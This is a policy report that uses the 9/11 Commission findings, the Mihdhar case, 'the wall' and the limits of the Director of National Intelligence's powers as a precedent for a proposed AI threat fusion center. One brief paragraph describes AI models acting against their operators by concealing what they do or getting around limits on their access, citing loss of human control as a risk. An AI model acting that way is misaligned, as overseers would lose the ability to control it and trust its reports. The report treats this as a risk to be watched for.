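# US Fusion Centers and Post-9/11 Information Sharing as a Precedent for AI Warning

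## The post-9/11 reforms and why they are compared with AI warning

On 11 September 2001, nineteen hijackers sent by the Islamist group al-Qaeda seized four airliners. They flew three of them into the World Trade Center in New York and the Pentagon outside Washington, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. The 9/11 Commission, the ten-member bipartisan panel that investigated the attacks, counted more than 2,600 dead at the World Trade Center, 125 at the Pentagon and 256 on the planes. Several US agencies had reports relevant to the plot, but nobody had put them together.

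Congress and the White House responded by changing how American agencies share intelligence. They created a Director of National Intelligence, whose office (ODNI) coordinates the agencies, and a National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which combines what those agencies know about terrorism. They also ordered common rules, standards and systems for sharing terrorism information, called the Information Sharing Environment. States and cities meanwhile opened fusion centers, local offices that exchange threat information with the federal government and receive federal money and staff.

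"Fusion" here means combining reports from separate sources so that analysts can draw conclusions no single source supports. The word covers two kinds of office with very different track records. The NCTC is a single federal body that works with highly classified intelligence. There are about 80 state and local centers, according to the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, and much of their material comes from police officers. Proposals that use the word "fusion" do not always specify which kind.

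In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a former Pentagon official, called for an AI Threat Fusion Center where intelligence agencies and frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, would pool what they know about dangers from AI. She named the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) as a model, citing its legal oversight, secure facilities, vetted staff and power to bring agencies together. She did not examine how well the center has warned of attacks, though its legal design is worth copying only if those warnings were good.

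### The divisions before 2001

The intelligence community is the group of agencies that collect and analyse intelligence, including the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and parts of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The 9/11 Commission wrote in the preface to its report of "fault lines" between foreign and domestic intelligence, and between and within agencies.

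The separation of foreign and domestic intelligence was partly deliberate. After the Second World War the government gave foreign intelligence to the new CIA, while FBI director J. Edgar Hoover defended his bureau's domestic role against all rivals. In the 1970s congressional investigators found that the FBI had spied on political figures, including Martin Luther King, and had run a covert programme against domestic organisations from 1956 to 1971. The 9/11 Commission's *Counterterrorism Evolves* reports that the share of Americans with a highly favourable view of the bureau fell from 84% to 37%, and that the FBI lost its Domestic Intelligence Division.

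In 1976 the attorney general issued guidelines that set new limits on collecting intelligence inside the country. In 1978 Congress required a court to review surveillance of foreign agents on US soil, and judges later read that law as allowing such surveillance only where foreign intelligence was its "primary purpose". Justice Department lawyers feared that a judge would throw out a case if prosecutors seemed to be directing intelligence warrants, so in July 1995 the department adopted formal procedures for what FBI intelligence investigators could pass to prosecutors. The resulting barrier, known as "the wall", slowed the movement of information, but it grew out of rules that protected Americans from their own government, so removing it had drawbacks as well as benefits.

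The FBI was also divided internally. Its 56 field offices largely set their own priorities, and it assigned each investigation to a single "office of origin". The New York office had charge of all cases on Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, so most of the bureau's knowledge of the group was there, and other offices had little reason to spend time on work for which they would get no credit. The Commission said the FBI "lacked the ability to know what it knew". Agents wrote up their interviews, but nobody condensed the records into reports that others could find, and an analyst's access often depended on knowing the right squad.

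Secrecy rules divided the agencies further. To read a classified report, a person needed a security clearance and also had to show a need for that particular report. This "need to know" rule depended on someone knowing in advance who would need what. Whoever collected the information usually made that decision. Executive Order 12958 of 1995 defined "control" of information as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to it. Officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little.

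The 9/11 Commission's *How to Do It?*, the chapter that sets out its plan for reorganising the government, proposed the opposite default, "need to share", under which holders of information are expected to pass it on. Both defaults carry risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Information* says that disclosure can do serious damage, but that intelligence is a waste of money if it never reaches the officials who need it.

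Local police had even less access. Few officers had clearances, and their main link to federal intelligence was the FBI's Joint Terrorism Task Forces, in which detectives work beside federal agents. Richard Falkenrath, a deputy commissioner of the New York police in the years after the attacks, described the task forces as the only established channel with consistent value, though most of the information shared through them concerned particular cases. His remark appears in Opportunity Ohio's *Consolidate Domestic Intelligence* (2017), a paper hostile to the fusion centers, which were a rival channel. Patrol officers had no obvious place to report something odd, and federal analysts with a general worry had no routine way to tell them what to look for.

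### The six steps of a warning

A warning is a judgement that a harm is becoming likely, delivered in time to someone who can act on it. Producing and delivering one takes six steps. The Commission used a hypothetical case to show how the NCTC should work, and that case includes all six.

| Step | What happens | The Commission's imaginary case |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Someone observes a sign of danger and records it | The NSA, which intercepts communications, discovers that a suspected terrorist is travelling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur |
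| Sharing | The collector lets others see the report | NSA experts at the NCTC work on it with colleagues from other agencies |
| Combination | Analysts set the report beside other sources | The analysts study who the travellers are and where they may be going |
| Judgement | Someone decides how likely and how serious the harm is | The NCTC brings the findings together into a warning |
| Delivery | The warning reaches people with the power to act, in a form they can use | The CIA, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI learn what the case requires of each |
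| Action | Those people do something about it | The CIA takes up the case overseas, homeland security officers watch the entry points, and the FBI works inside the country |

Part of the case really happened. In January 2000, US intelligence spotted two of the future 9/11 hijackers in Kuala Lumpur, then lost track of them as they passed through Bangkok.

In practice the steps overlap and repeat. Officers who follow a suspect produce new reports, and the Commission wanted the NCTC to track the case and change the plan as those reports came in. But it helps to consider the steps separately, because each can fail while the others work, and fixing one may not fix another.

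Information sharing can itself fail in several ways. The 9/11 Commission described reports that nobody requested, though anyone with access could have, reports that were sent only through a restricted channel, and reports that someone requested but was not given. A searchable database helps with the first problem but does little about the last.

More sharing can also make judgement harder. The Commission found that by 2004, officials anxious not to repeat the mistakes of 2001 were circulating practically every reported threat, however dubious, even to the president. David Cattler, a former head of the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, made a similar point in a 2026 AFCEA article, *AI, Data-Sharing and Avoiding the Next ‘Failure of Imagination’*. He argued that information can now move, but that it is harder for institutions to reach a common understanding of it quickly.

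Collection can fail too, when the people in a position to notice something do not know that it matters. The same article reports that Seth Jones, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told a House committee in July 2026 that fusion centers and most state and local bodies "don't even know what to look for" when the threat comes from a foreign state. This is one expert's opinion, but better computer links would not fix the problem he describes.

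An FBI memo from 2001 is an example of failed delivery. That July, an agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters that bin Laden might be sending followers to American flight schools. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit investigative newsroom, no one in the bureau's bin Laden unit saw the memo until after the attacks.

### A short timeline

- **September 2001.** Al-Qaeda attacks New York and Washington.
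- **2003 onwards.** The new Department of Homeland Security opens. States set up the first fusion centers in these years, and the department makes them its main route into state and local intelligence.
- **July 2004.** The 9/11 Commission publishes its report.
- **December 2004.** Congress passes the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which creates the Director of National Intelligence, establishes the NCTC in law and orders the Information Sharing Environment.
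- **August 2007.** A second law, the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act, puts federal support for fusion centers on a statutory footing.
- **October 2012.** A Senate subcommittee publishes an investigation that condemns the centers' intelligence work.
- **August 2025.** Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announces deep cuts at ODNI.
- **June to November 2026.** The cuts continue under an acting director, Bill Pulte. His successor, Jay Clayton, takes office in August and begins asking some former staff to return.

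The size of the cuts is hard to determine because the government classifies the exact headcount. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the 2025 plan put the planned reduction at nearly 50%. CBS News, citing a senior ODNI official, reported a target of about 1,300 employees, down from roughly 2,000 that February, a cut closer to a third.

The office shrank beyond that target. It had about 1,300 people by mid-June 2026, according to *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and fewer than 1,000 by November, according to an NBC News report cited in *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026). Many of those who left were detailees, on loan to ODNI from the CIA and other agencies, whose managers ordered them back to their home agencies. Clayton's rehiring effort has so far focused on them.

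Officials told the Inquirer that the NCTC had not suffered much. Offices whose work is closer to AI fared worse. Gabbard's plan moved the core work of ODNI's centers for biosecurity and for cyber threats into other parts of the office, including the National Intelligence Council, which writes assessments for the whole intelligence community. About 20 of the council's own people then left or lost their posts in 2026. A new AI center inside ODNI would therefore be part of a much smaller office than the one that existed two years ago.

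### Who knows what about AI threats

Knowledge about AI threats is also scattered, though it is divided differently. Frontier developers know the most about their own models because they test them before release and can see how customers use them, including the prompts of someone who appears to be seeking help with a weapon or a computer intrusion. But a company generally cannot tell who that customer works for, or whether the request fits a pattern that an intelligence agency has seen elsewhere.

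Civilian government testers hold a second body of knowledge. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models for abilities that bear on national security, such as hacking and biology. It has also examined foreign systems, including the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, according to Horizon's mid-2026 survey, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in 2025. This research body inside the science and technology ministry tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and studies how well their safeguards hold. Both organizations can learn things about a model that its developer missed, but they depend on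 developers for access to unreleased systems.

Intelligence agencies watch the foreign actors. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 put the Director of National Intelligence in charge of setting priorities for collection and analysis on foreign AI, and told the NSA to work with willing companies to protect their technology. These agencies may know that a foreign service is seeking a particular capability, but they do not routinely see what happens on a company's servers. Since October 2026 one intelligence chief, Clayton, has also run the White House's AI portfolio (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

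This looks much like 2001, in that several parties each hold part of the knowledge and have no settled place to combine it. Hersman saw the consequences in June 2026, when the government forced the developer Anthropic to withdraw two models over a security concern that the company disputed, then agreed to their return about two and a half weeks later. She wrote that the two sides had no shared set of facts to argue from and made up the rules as they went.

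The two cases differ, however, in who holds the information. The CIA and the FBI answered to the same president, and Congress could change their duties in a single law. Much of the knowledge about AI belongs to private companies, which have trade secrets to protect and reason to fear that a regulator or prosecutor will use what they disclose against them. The British institute answers to another government.

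### Four kinds of AI threat

"AI threat" covers dangers that show themselves in different ways, and a system that catches one may be blind to another.

The most familiar AI threat is misuse by people, such as a criminal, terrorist group or state using a model to break into computers or work on a biological weapon. There is a human plotter, as in counterterrorism, and the evidence is likely to be split between the developer's records and whatever government agencies know about the plotter.

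A dangerous capability is something harmful that a model can do, whether or not anyone has tried to use it that way. The first sign usually comes from a test. Hersman cites a 2025 benchmark on which AI models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but notes that it measured knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. Much of the work of warning about a dangerous capability is judging what such a score means outside the test.

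Theft is a third kind. An intruder or an insider may copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and then run the model without the developer's safeguards. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers. A developer might notice strange traffic while an intelligence agency hears of the foreign effort behind it, so detecting theft resembles the older work of catching spies.

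The last kind is a model acting against its operators' intentions, for instance by concealing what it is doing or getting around limits on its access. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* lists loss of human control among the risks that researchers expect as systems take longer actions on their own. Such a case may involve no human plotter, and therefore no phone calls for the NSA to intercept and no border crossings. The early evidence would probably be in the developer's own tests and logs.

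American counterterrorism agencies built their system to identify people and track their travel and contacts. Misuse and theft still involve people who could be tracked this way, but dangerous capabilities need not. A model acting on its own may leave no trace that border checks or wiretaps would detect. The question is therefore which parts of the counterterrorism design would work for which of these four threats.

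## What the 9/11 Commission found and what it recommended

The 2004 reforms followed from the 9/11 Commission's diagnosis of what had gone wrong, which relied heavily on one case. In January 2000 the CIA was watching Khalid al-Mihdhar. He later spent several months in California under his real name, and twenty months after the CIA had been watching him, he helped hijack the plane that struck the Pentagon. Many things went wrong in that time, and better information sharing would have fixed only some of them.

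### The lost trail

In late 1999 the NSA analysed communications linked to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. According to the 9/11 Commission's *From Threat to Threat*, the communications indicated that members of "an operational cadre" would travel to Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, in early January. The analysts had only the first names Nawaf, Salem and Khalid.

The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), the chapter that sets out its conclusions about the failure, explains that a check of the NSA's own database would quickly have produced Nawaf's full name, Nawaf al-Hazmi. The State Department could then have found that he held a US visa, issued in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia, at almost the same time as Khalid's. But the NSA thought its job was to answer requests from agencies such as the CIA, and nobody asked it to check the name.

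The CIA identified Khalid as Mihdhar and followed him from Yemen to Kuala Lumpur, where he arrived on 5 January. The political scientist Amy Zegart writes in *Spying Blind* (2007) that by the time the gathering there ended, the agency had his photograph, full name and passport number, and knew he held a multiple-entry US visa.

On 8 January Mihdhar, Hazmi and a third man flew to Bangkok. CIA officers there got word too late to meet the flight, and the agency lost track of the three men. The head of the CIA's bin Laden unit told his superiors on 12 January that surveillance in Kuala Lumpur was continuing, and on 14 January that officials were still tracking the men. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anyone was tracking them. On 15 January Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles.

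In early March, CIA officers in Bangkok reported that Hazmi had taken a United Airlines flight to Los Angeles on 15 January. The CIA did not tell the FBI or ask the State Department to put either man on TIPOFF, the list of suspected terrorists that consular officers and border inspectors checked.

The CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) found that between January and March 2000, 50 to 60 people, including officers on loan from the FBI and the NSA, read at least one of six cables about the men's travel. One of the FBI officers drafted a message to the bureau on 5 January, but nobody sent it, apparently because it was in the wrong format or needed editing. The same day, another officer cabled colleagues that the FBI already had the information about Mihdhar. The inspector general could not establish whether that was true,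 and found no sign that anyone at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had checked. The 9/11 Commission concluded that the FBI had not learned of the visa.

Secrecy is an equally poor explanation for the failure to use the watchlist. In December 1999 the center had reminded every CIA field office of its duty to report suspected terrorists for listing. The CIA Office of Inspector General nevertheless concluded that there was "no coherent, functioning watchlisting program". According to Zegart, one CIA employee told congressional investigators that he did not think it "incumbent" even on the bin Laden unit to list people like Mihdhar.

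### Four more chances in 2001

The 9/11 Commission identified four occasions in 2001 when the CIA, the FBI or both could have picked up Mihdhar's trail again. In January an informant who worked with both agencies said he was 90% certain that a photograph from Kuala Lumpur showed Khallad, a senior bin Laden aide. Khallad had helped to direct the bombing of the USS Cole, an American destroyer, in Yemen three months earlier, so the identification linked Mihdhar to a known mass killer. The FBI agent who dealt with the informant did not speak his language, and the CIA officer with them did not usually stop to translate. The identification went into internal CIA reports that the agent was not authorized to see.

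In May a CIA officer assigned to the FBI, whom the Commission calls "John", reread the old cables and decided that "something bad was definitely up". The cables covered Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. But John was worried about an attack in Southeast Asia, and he did not ask his FBI counterpart whether the men might be in the United States.

On 11 June, analysts from the two agencies met the New York FBI agents investigating the Cole bombing. An FBI analyst showed the agents three photographs from Kuala Lumpur, and they asked why someone had been following the people in them. She had found NSA reports that tied Mihdhar to the suspected facility in the Middle East, but the reports carried a warning not to pass their contents to criminal investigators without permission, so she did not share them. A CIA analyst in the room knew about the visa and the Los Angeles flight but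 did not mention them, and nobody asked him. Two days later Mihdhar received a new US visa, and on 4 July he flew to New York.

The search finally began in August, because John had asked an FBI analyst at the CIA to go through the Kuala Lumpur files in her free time. On 21 August she found the cable about Hazmi's flight and saw at once what it meant. The next day the immigration service told her that Mihdhar had re-entered the country in July. Both men went onto the watchlist on 24 August (Zegart gives the date as the 23rd). On 28 August FBI headquarters sent the New York office a search request labelled "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. The office assigned it to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked local records and a hotel, and on 11 September he wrote to the Los Angeles office for help.

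The Commission believed that a bigger and better search, with some luck, might have found Mihdhar and Hazmi, and that holding them on immigration charges or as witnesses in the Cole case could have derailed the plot. It was more doubtful that watchlisting them would have done so, because al-Qaeda had coped when other operatives failed to enter the country and neither man was a pilot.

Two other leads pointed towards aviation. In his July memo, the Phoenix agent had recommended, among other things, that the FBI list the country's civil aviation schools and contact them. But he was thinking mainly of bombs on aircraft. The 9/11 Commission did not believe that acting promptly on his memo would have uncovered the plot, but doing so might have made headquarters take the next case more seriously.

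That case began on 15 August, when the FBI in Minneapolis opened an investigation of Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The local agents wanted to search his laptop, but FBI headquarters thought the evidence was too weak for a warrant. On 23 August the CIA's director, George Tenet, was briefed on the arrest under the title "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He considered it the FBI's business. The FBI's acting director did not hear of the case until 11 September.

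### How the wall grew

The 9/11 Commission described how "the wall" spread beyond the Justice Department's 1995 procedures that gave rise to it. Those procedures covered only what FBI agents could pass to criminal prosecutors, not what agents could tell each other. The Justice Department office that presented the FBI's warrant requests to the surveillance court made itself the gatekeeper for everything agents passed to prosecutors, and threatened to stop presenting the requests if it could not control that information. The FBI's deputy director told agents that too much sharing could be a career stopper. Agents came to believe that they could not share anything obtained under a surveillance warrant with colleagues on criminal cases, and later that they could not share any intelligence with them.

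In December 1999 the attorney general ordered warnings on certain reports that might derive from court-approved surveillance. *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe 2004), a study for the Commission's staff, found that the NSA thought it too much trouble to work out which reports these were, so it put the warning on everything it wrote about bin Laden. The analyst at the June meeting kept quiet because of this warning.

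In August one of the Cole investigators saw the request to look for Mihdhar and wanted to join the search. The same analyst told him that the wall forbade it and that he must destroy his copy. He replied that "someday someone will die". According to Grewe, the 1995 procedures did not apply, because the information came from the NSA and the CIA, and the man asking for it was an agent, not a prosecutor. By then the analyst had obtained permission to share the NSA material, but did not tell him.

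John Ashcroft, the attorney general at the time of the attacks, had testified that the 1995 documents caused these failures. Grewe gives strong evidence that they did not cause them directly. The documents may still be partly to blame, because the rules had become so tangled that everyone involved misread them, in the direction that was safer for their careers. Repealing the written rules would have helped only if officials had also stopped following the stricter rules they wrongly believed were in force.

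### Four failures, of which sharing was only a part

The 9/11 Commission sorted what went wrong into failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management.

The failure of imagination that the Commission described was a failure to apply established methods for anticipating surprise attacks. It wrote that these methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried". Since Pearl Harbor, intelligence agencies had learned to work out how an enemy might strike, list the signs that would give the plan away, collect information on those signs, and prepare defences. The Counterterrorist Center never did this for aircraft used as weapons. If it had, "terrorist suspects taking lessons on large jets" might have been on a list of warning signs when the Minneapolis report came in.

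The policy failure was that neither President Clinton nor President Bush mounted an effort to match the danger. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before 11 September, and the Commission acknowledged that major action is hardest while a problem still looks small. The capabilities failure was that the government relied on late Cold War tools. Air defence planners, for instance, considered hijacked planes only if they came from overseas.

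The Mihdhar case was a failure of management. In December 1998 Tenet wrote to senior officials that "We are at war" with bin Laden and that he wanted no resources spared. The head of the NSA thought the memo was meant for the CIA, while CIA officials, who believed they were already doing all they could, thought it was meant for everyone else. Something similar happened after Bangkok. The head of the bin Laden unit told the Commission that he had not thought it his job to tell others what to do, and a senior CIA official said that everyone involved was responsible.

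The 9/11 Commission returned to this point in its recommendations. Labels such as "watchlisting", "information sharing" and "connecting the dots", it wrote, "describe the symptoms, not the disease". It identified the underlying problem as the lack of anyone firmly in charge of a case, with the power to draw information from any agency, assign tasks and check that they were done. It distinguished cooperation, in which one agency defines a problem and asks others for help, from joint action, in which people from several agencies define the problem together from the start. Citing the Commission only in support of more information sharing omits these findings about how agencies should manage cases and work together.

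One episode in the Commission's own account supports this reading. In the weeks around the turn of the millennium, after arrests in Jordan and at the Canadian border, the government shared information about terrorism as never before. FBI officials who normally disclosed little briefed cabinet members in person. Senior officials were paying attention and asking questions, though no law had changed. Yet even with this much sharing, the CIA found Mihdhar in Kuala Lumpur during those same weeks and lost track of him within days.

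### The argument for need to share

The Commission's case for "need to share" was about incentives. An official who released a secret to the wrong person risked prosecution, a civil penalty or discipline at work, and would get little thanks if the release helped. An official who withheld a report that might have saved lives risked nothing. Officials also faced no penalty for giving a document a higher classification than it needed. Under those conditions, a sensible person withholds information, even though the government as a whole might be better off if everyone shared more.

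The 9/11 Commission therefore recommended that information procedures reward sharing, though it did not specify the reward. It also proposed that when officers first write a report, they should separate what they learned from how they learned it, and begin with the most shareable version that is still meaningful, so that as many people as possible can read it. Readers who needed more could ask for it, the network's rules would determine whether they got it, and an audit trail would record who had looked. The Commission reasoned that specialists far from headquarters cannot ask a useful question about a report unless they first see some clue that it exists.

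The Commission drew its proposal for the network from a Markle Foundation task force of specialists in national security, technology and law. At the time, each agency kept its own database, mostly for its own staff. Under the Markle design, agencies would still hold their own data, but users could search across all the databases. Security would depend on controlling access to particular data rather than to the whole system. Dempsey (2004), in *Moving from 'Need to Know' to 'Need to Share'*, presented the plan on the task force's behalf as the SHARE Network. The plan included guidelines on privacy and due process, and oversight inside the agencies and by Congress. The Commission thought the technology already existed but that rules on who could acquire and use the data were missing.

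Finally, the Commission recommended that agencies act jointly under one responsible office. It proposed a national counterterrorism center to plan operations as well as analyse intelligence, and a national intelligence director to oversee the agencies.

These remedies would have helped at different points in the Mihdhar case. A report with its source removed could have let the FBI analyst tell the New York agents at their June meeting that Mihdhar had a link to the facility in the Middle East, which they knew from the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in Africa. A searchable network would also have helped her, because when she looked for Mihdhar in Intelink, a shared intelligence database, before that meeting, she found nothing about his visa. The CIA had not circulated its reports. Neither remedy does much about the lapse by the 50 to 60 people who had already read the cables. The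 proposal to put a particular person in charge is the one relevant to that lapse and to the "Routine" search in August.

A second inquiry, the WMD Commission, objected to the word "sharing" itself. The commission was a presidential panel that examined intelligence on weapons of mass destruction after the failure in Iraq. *Information Sharing*, a chapter of its 2005 report, argued that the word implies that the agency that collects information owns it and may decide whether to give some away. The panel believed that the information belongs to the government and that officials hold it in trust for the nation, so it preferred "information access" or "information integration". If the government owns a report, the agency that collected it has to justify withholding it, rather than treat a colleague's request as a favour.

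The panel also warned that even an accidental leak can get an agent killed or ruin a collection system that cost billions of dollars. It wanted one official to be responsible for both sharing and security, so that neither side could simply block the other. Its Iraq study described a kind of failure that does not appear in the 9/11 story, in which poor sharing can leave a false alarm uncorrected. Early reports that cast doubt on an informant known as Curveball never circulated widely among analysts.

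### Hindsight

The 9/11 Commission listed ten chances that the government missed. Zegart's book lists 23, eleven at the CIA and twelve at the FBI. She attributed them not to careless people but to cultures that resisted new tasks, promotion systems that rewarded the wrong work, and a structure in which nobody could match resources to priorities. The FBI, for example, declared terrorism its first priority in 1998, but only 6% of its staff were working on it on 11 September 2001. Zegart's *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies* traced the lack of change to the nature of bureaucracies, the self-interest of politicians and officials, and the fragmented structure of the federal government. All three were still present when Congress passed its reforms in 2004.

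An old objection to lists of missed chances is that the warnings were harder to recognize at the time. The Commission opens its conclusions by quoting Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of Pearl Harbor, who observed that signals pointing to an attack are much easier to tell from irrelevant ones, often called noise, after the attack has happened. There was a lot of noise before 9/11. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, told the Commission that there were tens of thousands of warnings about terrorism, and probably hundreds of thousands. Schneier's *Intelligence Analysis and the Connect-the-Dots Metaphor*, an essay prompted by the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, adds that collecting more data makes the search harder because it adds more noise.

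Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, criticised the reforms. In a passage reproduced in *Richard Posner on the 9/11 Commission Report*, he argued that missed opportunities are easy to find in hindsight, and that it is then tempting to blame a faulty system and change it, when bad luck, a skilful enemy or the number of possible targets might explain the outcome just as well. In the book that followed, Posner accused the Commission and Congress of exaggerating the benefits of central control. According to Anderson (2005), in *Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks*, he thought that governments had probably already reached the limits of what they can do to prevent surprise, and that some reforms would solve one problem by making another worse.

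Richard Falkenrath, a deputy homeland security adviser in the Bush White House before he joined the New York police, had a related complaint. In a review essay on the 9/11 Commission's report, he praised its first nine chapters as history but argued that its recommendations did not follow from the events it described.

Zegart (2007) answered the charge of hindsight in *9/11*, a blog post about her book, by pointing to the 340 recommendations for intelligence reform that a dozen unclassified studies had made between 1991 and 2001. The government fully carried out 35 of them before the attacks and did nothing about 268. This record is good evidence that people knew about the weaknesses beforehand, but it isn't evidence that fixing them would have stopped the plot.

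The Commission's staff had a stronger case that the signals were readable. *Staff Statement 2* noted that al-Qaeda was by all accounts the country's top national security priority at the turn of 2000, and that analysts considered the sources behind the Kuala Lumpur lead among the very best on the group. But Cofer Black, who ran the Counterterrorist Center, told the Commission that the operation had been one among many, interesting but not yet critical. CIA officers also disputed their inspector general's findings, writing in the CIA's *Joint Response to OIG Report* that they had found serious problems with almost every charge they had time to check. Michael Hayden, a later CIA director, defended them in a statement carried by Small Wars Journal, saying that they had worked as hard as they could with inadequate resources. He upheld his predecessor's refusal to convene a board to consider disciplining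 them.

The noise argument is persuasive for the Phoenix memo and for the vague threat reports of that summer. It is weaker for Mihdhar, because officers had already singled him out, followed him, photographed him and twice gone back to his file. Nobody was responsible for seeing the case through, which supports the Commission's point about management more than the popular explanation that agencies failed to share information. Posner's doubt about the remedy is still reasonable, because the lack of anyone in charge of one case does not prove that a new director and a new center would put the right person in charge of the next. The 9/11 Commission also conceded that such a center might concentrate too much power in one place.

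## How the Director of National Intelligence coordinates agencies

Before 2005, the head of the CIA was also supposed to manage the rest of the intelligence community. The 9/11 Commission found that he had too many jobs, including briefing the president, and that managing the community usually suffered. He also could not control the other agencies' money, hire or fire most of their senior managers, or set common standards for their staff and computers.

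The 9/11 Commission wanted a national intelligence director who would receive the money for national intelligence, divide it among the agencies, and approve the people nominated to lead them. It acknowledged that under its plan the director would not run a major agency and so "may have a weaker base of support".

### What Congress gave the Director, and what it withheld

The law Congress passed in December 2004 made the Director of National Intelligence head of the intelligence community and the president's principal adviser on intelligence. The U.S. Code's *Director of National Intelligence* provision bars the Director from running the CIA or any other intelligence agency at the same time. The Commission had wanted the post inside the Executive Office of the President, but Congress required it to be outside.

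The Director's strongest power is over the budget. The Congressional Research Service (2024) put the national intelligence budget at $76.5 billion and the military intelligence budget at $29.8 billion for the 2024 fiscal year. The Director gives agencies guidance on the national budget, decides their combined request and presents it to the president. After Congress approves the money, the White House budget office releases it as the Director instructs, though it still passes through the departments that house the agencies. On the military budget, the Director only takes part in discussions that the Secretary of Defense leads.

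Moving money once the year has begun is harder. The U.S. Code lets the Director shift funds to a more urgent activity if the White House budget office approves, but the total taken from any one agency in a year must be below $150 million and below 5% of its national intelligence funds. The Director can exceed these limits only if the head of the department losing the money agrees.

The Director's power to move staff is similarly limited. The Director may set up a new national intelligence center and, in its first twelve months, transfer up to 100 staff to it from other agencies. Other transfers between agencies can last no more than two years and must follow procedures that the Director works out with the agencies concerned. Both kinds of transfer need the budget office's approval.

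Congress gave the Director more power over information. The Director has a right to see all intelligence related to national security that any federal body collects, unless the president or another law provides otherwise, and has the main authority over the rules for sharing it within the intelligence community. This right of access doesn't appear to extend outside government. It would cover an NSA report on a foreign hacking group, but probably not an AI company's record of what the same group asked its model to do.

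In section 1018 of the Act, Congress also protected the heads of departments by requiring the president to issue guidelines so that the Director's powers would be used in a way that "respects and does not abrogate" their legal responsibilities. This clause was one of the concessions needed to pass the law. Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had held up the bill in November 2004 because he feared that a strong Director would interfere with military commanders' access to the intelligence they relied on.

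Hunter was concerned about the Pentagon, which houses the NSA and the agencies that run spy satellites and analyse their images. The Secretary of Defense kept day-to-day control of these agencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of Defense pertaining to National Intelligence Program*, he must also make sure that their budgets meet the military's needs. The Director has a say in choosing the agencies' heads but cannot dismiss them. *Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities* (Best, Cumming and Masse, 2007) reported that some observers were already asking whether the Director had enough authority to do the job.

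### Getting a reluctant agency to share

If the NSA is slow to let analysts at other agencies read a certain kind of report, the Director can press it in several ways, but the NSA or the Secretary of Defense can counter each one.

The Director's quickest way to coordinate the agencies is to set priorities. The Director decides which subjects they should collect on and analyse, and settles conflicts when two of them want the same satellite or listening post. Ranking a subject highly makes the NSA more likely to produce reports on it, but the NSA may still restrict who reads them. The Director's power to assign work does not apply when the Secretary of Defense directs the same agencies under an arrangement the two have agreed.

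Budget guidance is a stronger threat, but it works slowly. The Director can tell the NSA that next year's budget request will depend on its record of sharing information. The Secretary of Defense can then attach objections when the budget goes to the president, and Congress may later approve a different amount. Cutting the NSA's funds would also mean it collects less of the intelligence other agencies want, so the Director has good reason not to carry out the threat.

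Common standards remove excuses for withholding information. If every agency labels its reports the same way, vets its staff to the same level and runs compatible computers, the NSA cannot claim that another agency's system is insecure or unable to read its files. But the NSA can meet all of these standards and still judge a particular report too sensitive to release.

Joint duty is meant to change the outlook of the people who make such judgements. Congress borrowed the idea from the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which required military officers to serve outside their own branch to win promotion. The 9/11 Commission credited that law with transforming the culture of the Defense Department. The 2004 Act required the Director to make service in more than one intelligence agency a condition of promotion to certain posts. Mike McConnell, the second Director, applied the rule to senior civilian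 jobs from 2007.

The hope behind joint duty is that someone who has worked at the CIA will know whom to call there, and will have experienced needing a report that the NSA was withholding. But agencies still choose whom to send, and a manager may prefer to send the people he will miss least. The effect also takes years, because officers who go on joint duty in their thirties may not hold senior positions until their fifties. The Mihdhar case is another reason not to expect too much, because the officers on loan who read the CIA's cables about his travel did not get the information to the FBI.

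If all of this fails, the Director can appeal to the president. This is the only step that can overrule a cabinet secretary, but the president must have time to consider the dispute and be inclined to side with the Director. Appealing too often, or losing an appeal, weakens the Director's authority in the next dispute.

### The Blair–Panetta dispute

The best-known appeal of this kind concerned the title of Director's representative in a foreign country. In most countries where the United States gathered intelligence, the CIA station chief, the agency's senior officer there, also held that title. In May 2009 Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and the third Director, claimed the right in a directive to choose someone else. He might want an NSA officer, for example, in a country where most of the American intelligence work was electronic eavesdropping.

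Leon Panetta, the director of the CIA, told his staff to disregard the directive. CIA officers worried that foreign intelligence services would no longer know which American to deal with. Both Panetta and the Director of National Intelligence could cite the 2004 Act, which made the Director of National Intelligence responsible for overseeing relations with foreign services and the head of the CIA responsible for coordinating them under that Director's guidance.

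The White House did not settle the matter until November, when it sided with the CIA and let station chiefs keep the role. Blair resigned the following May, after this and other disagreements.

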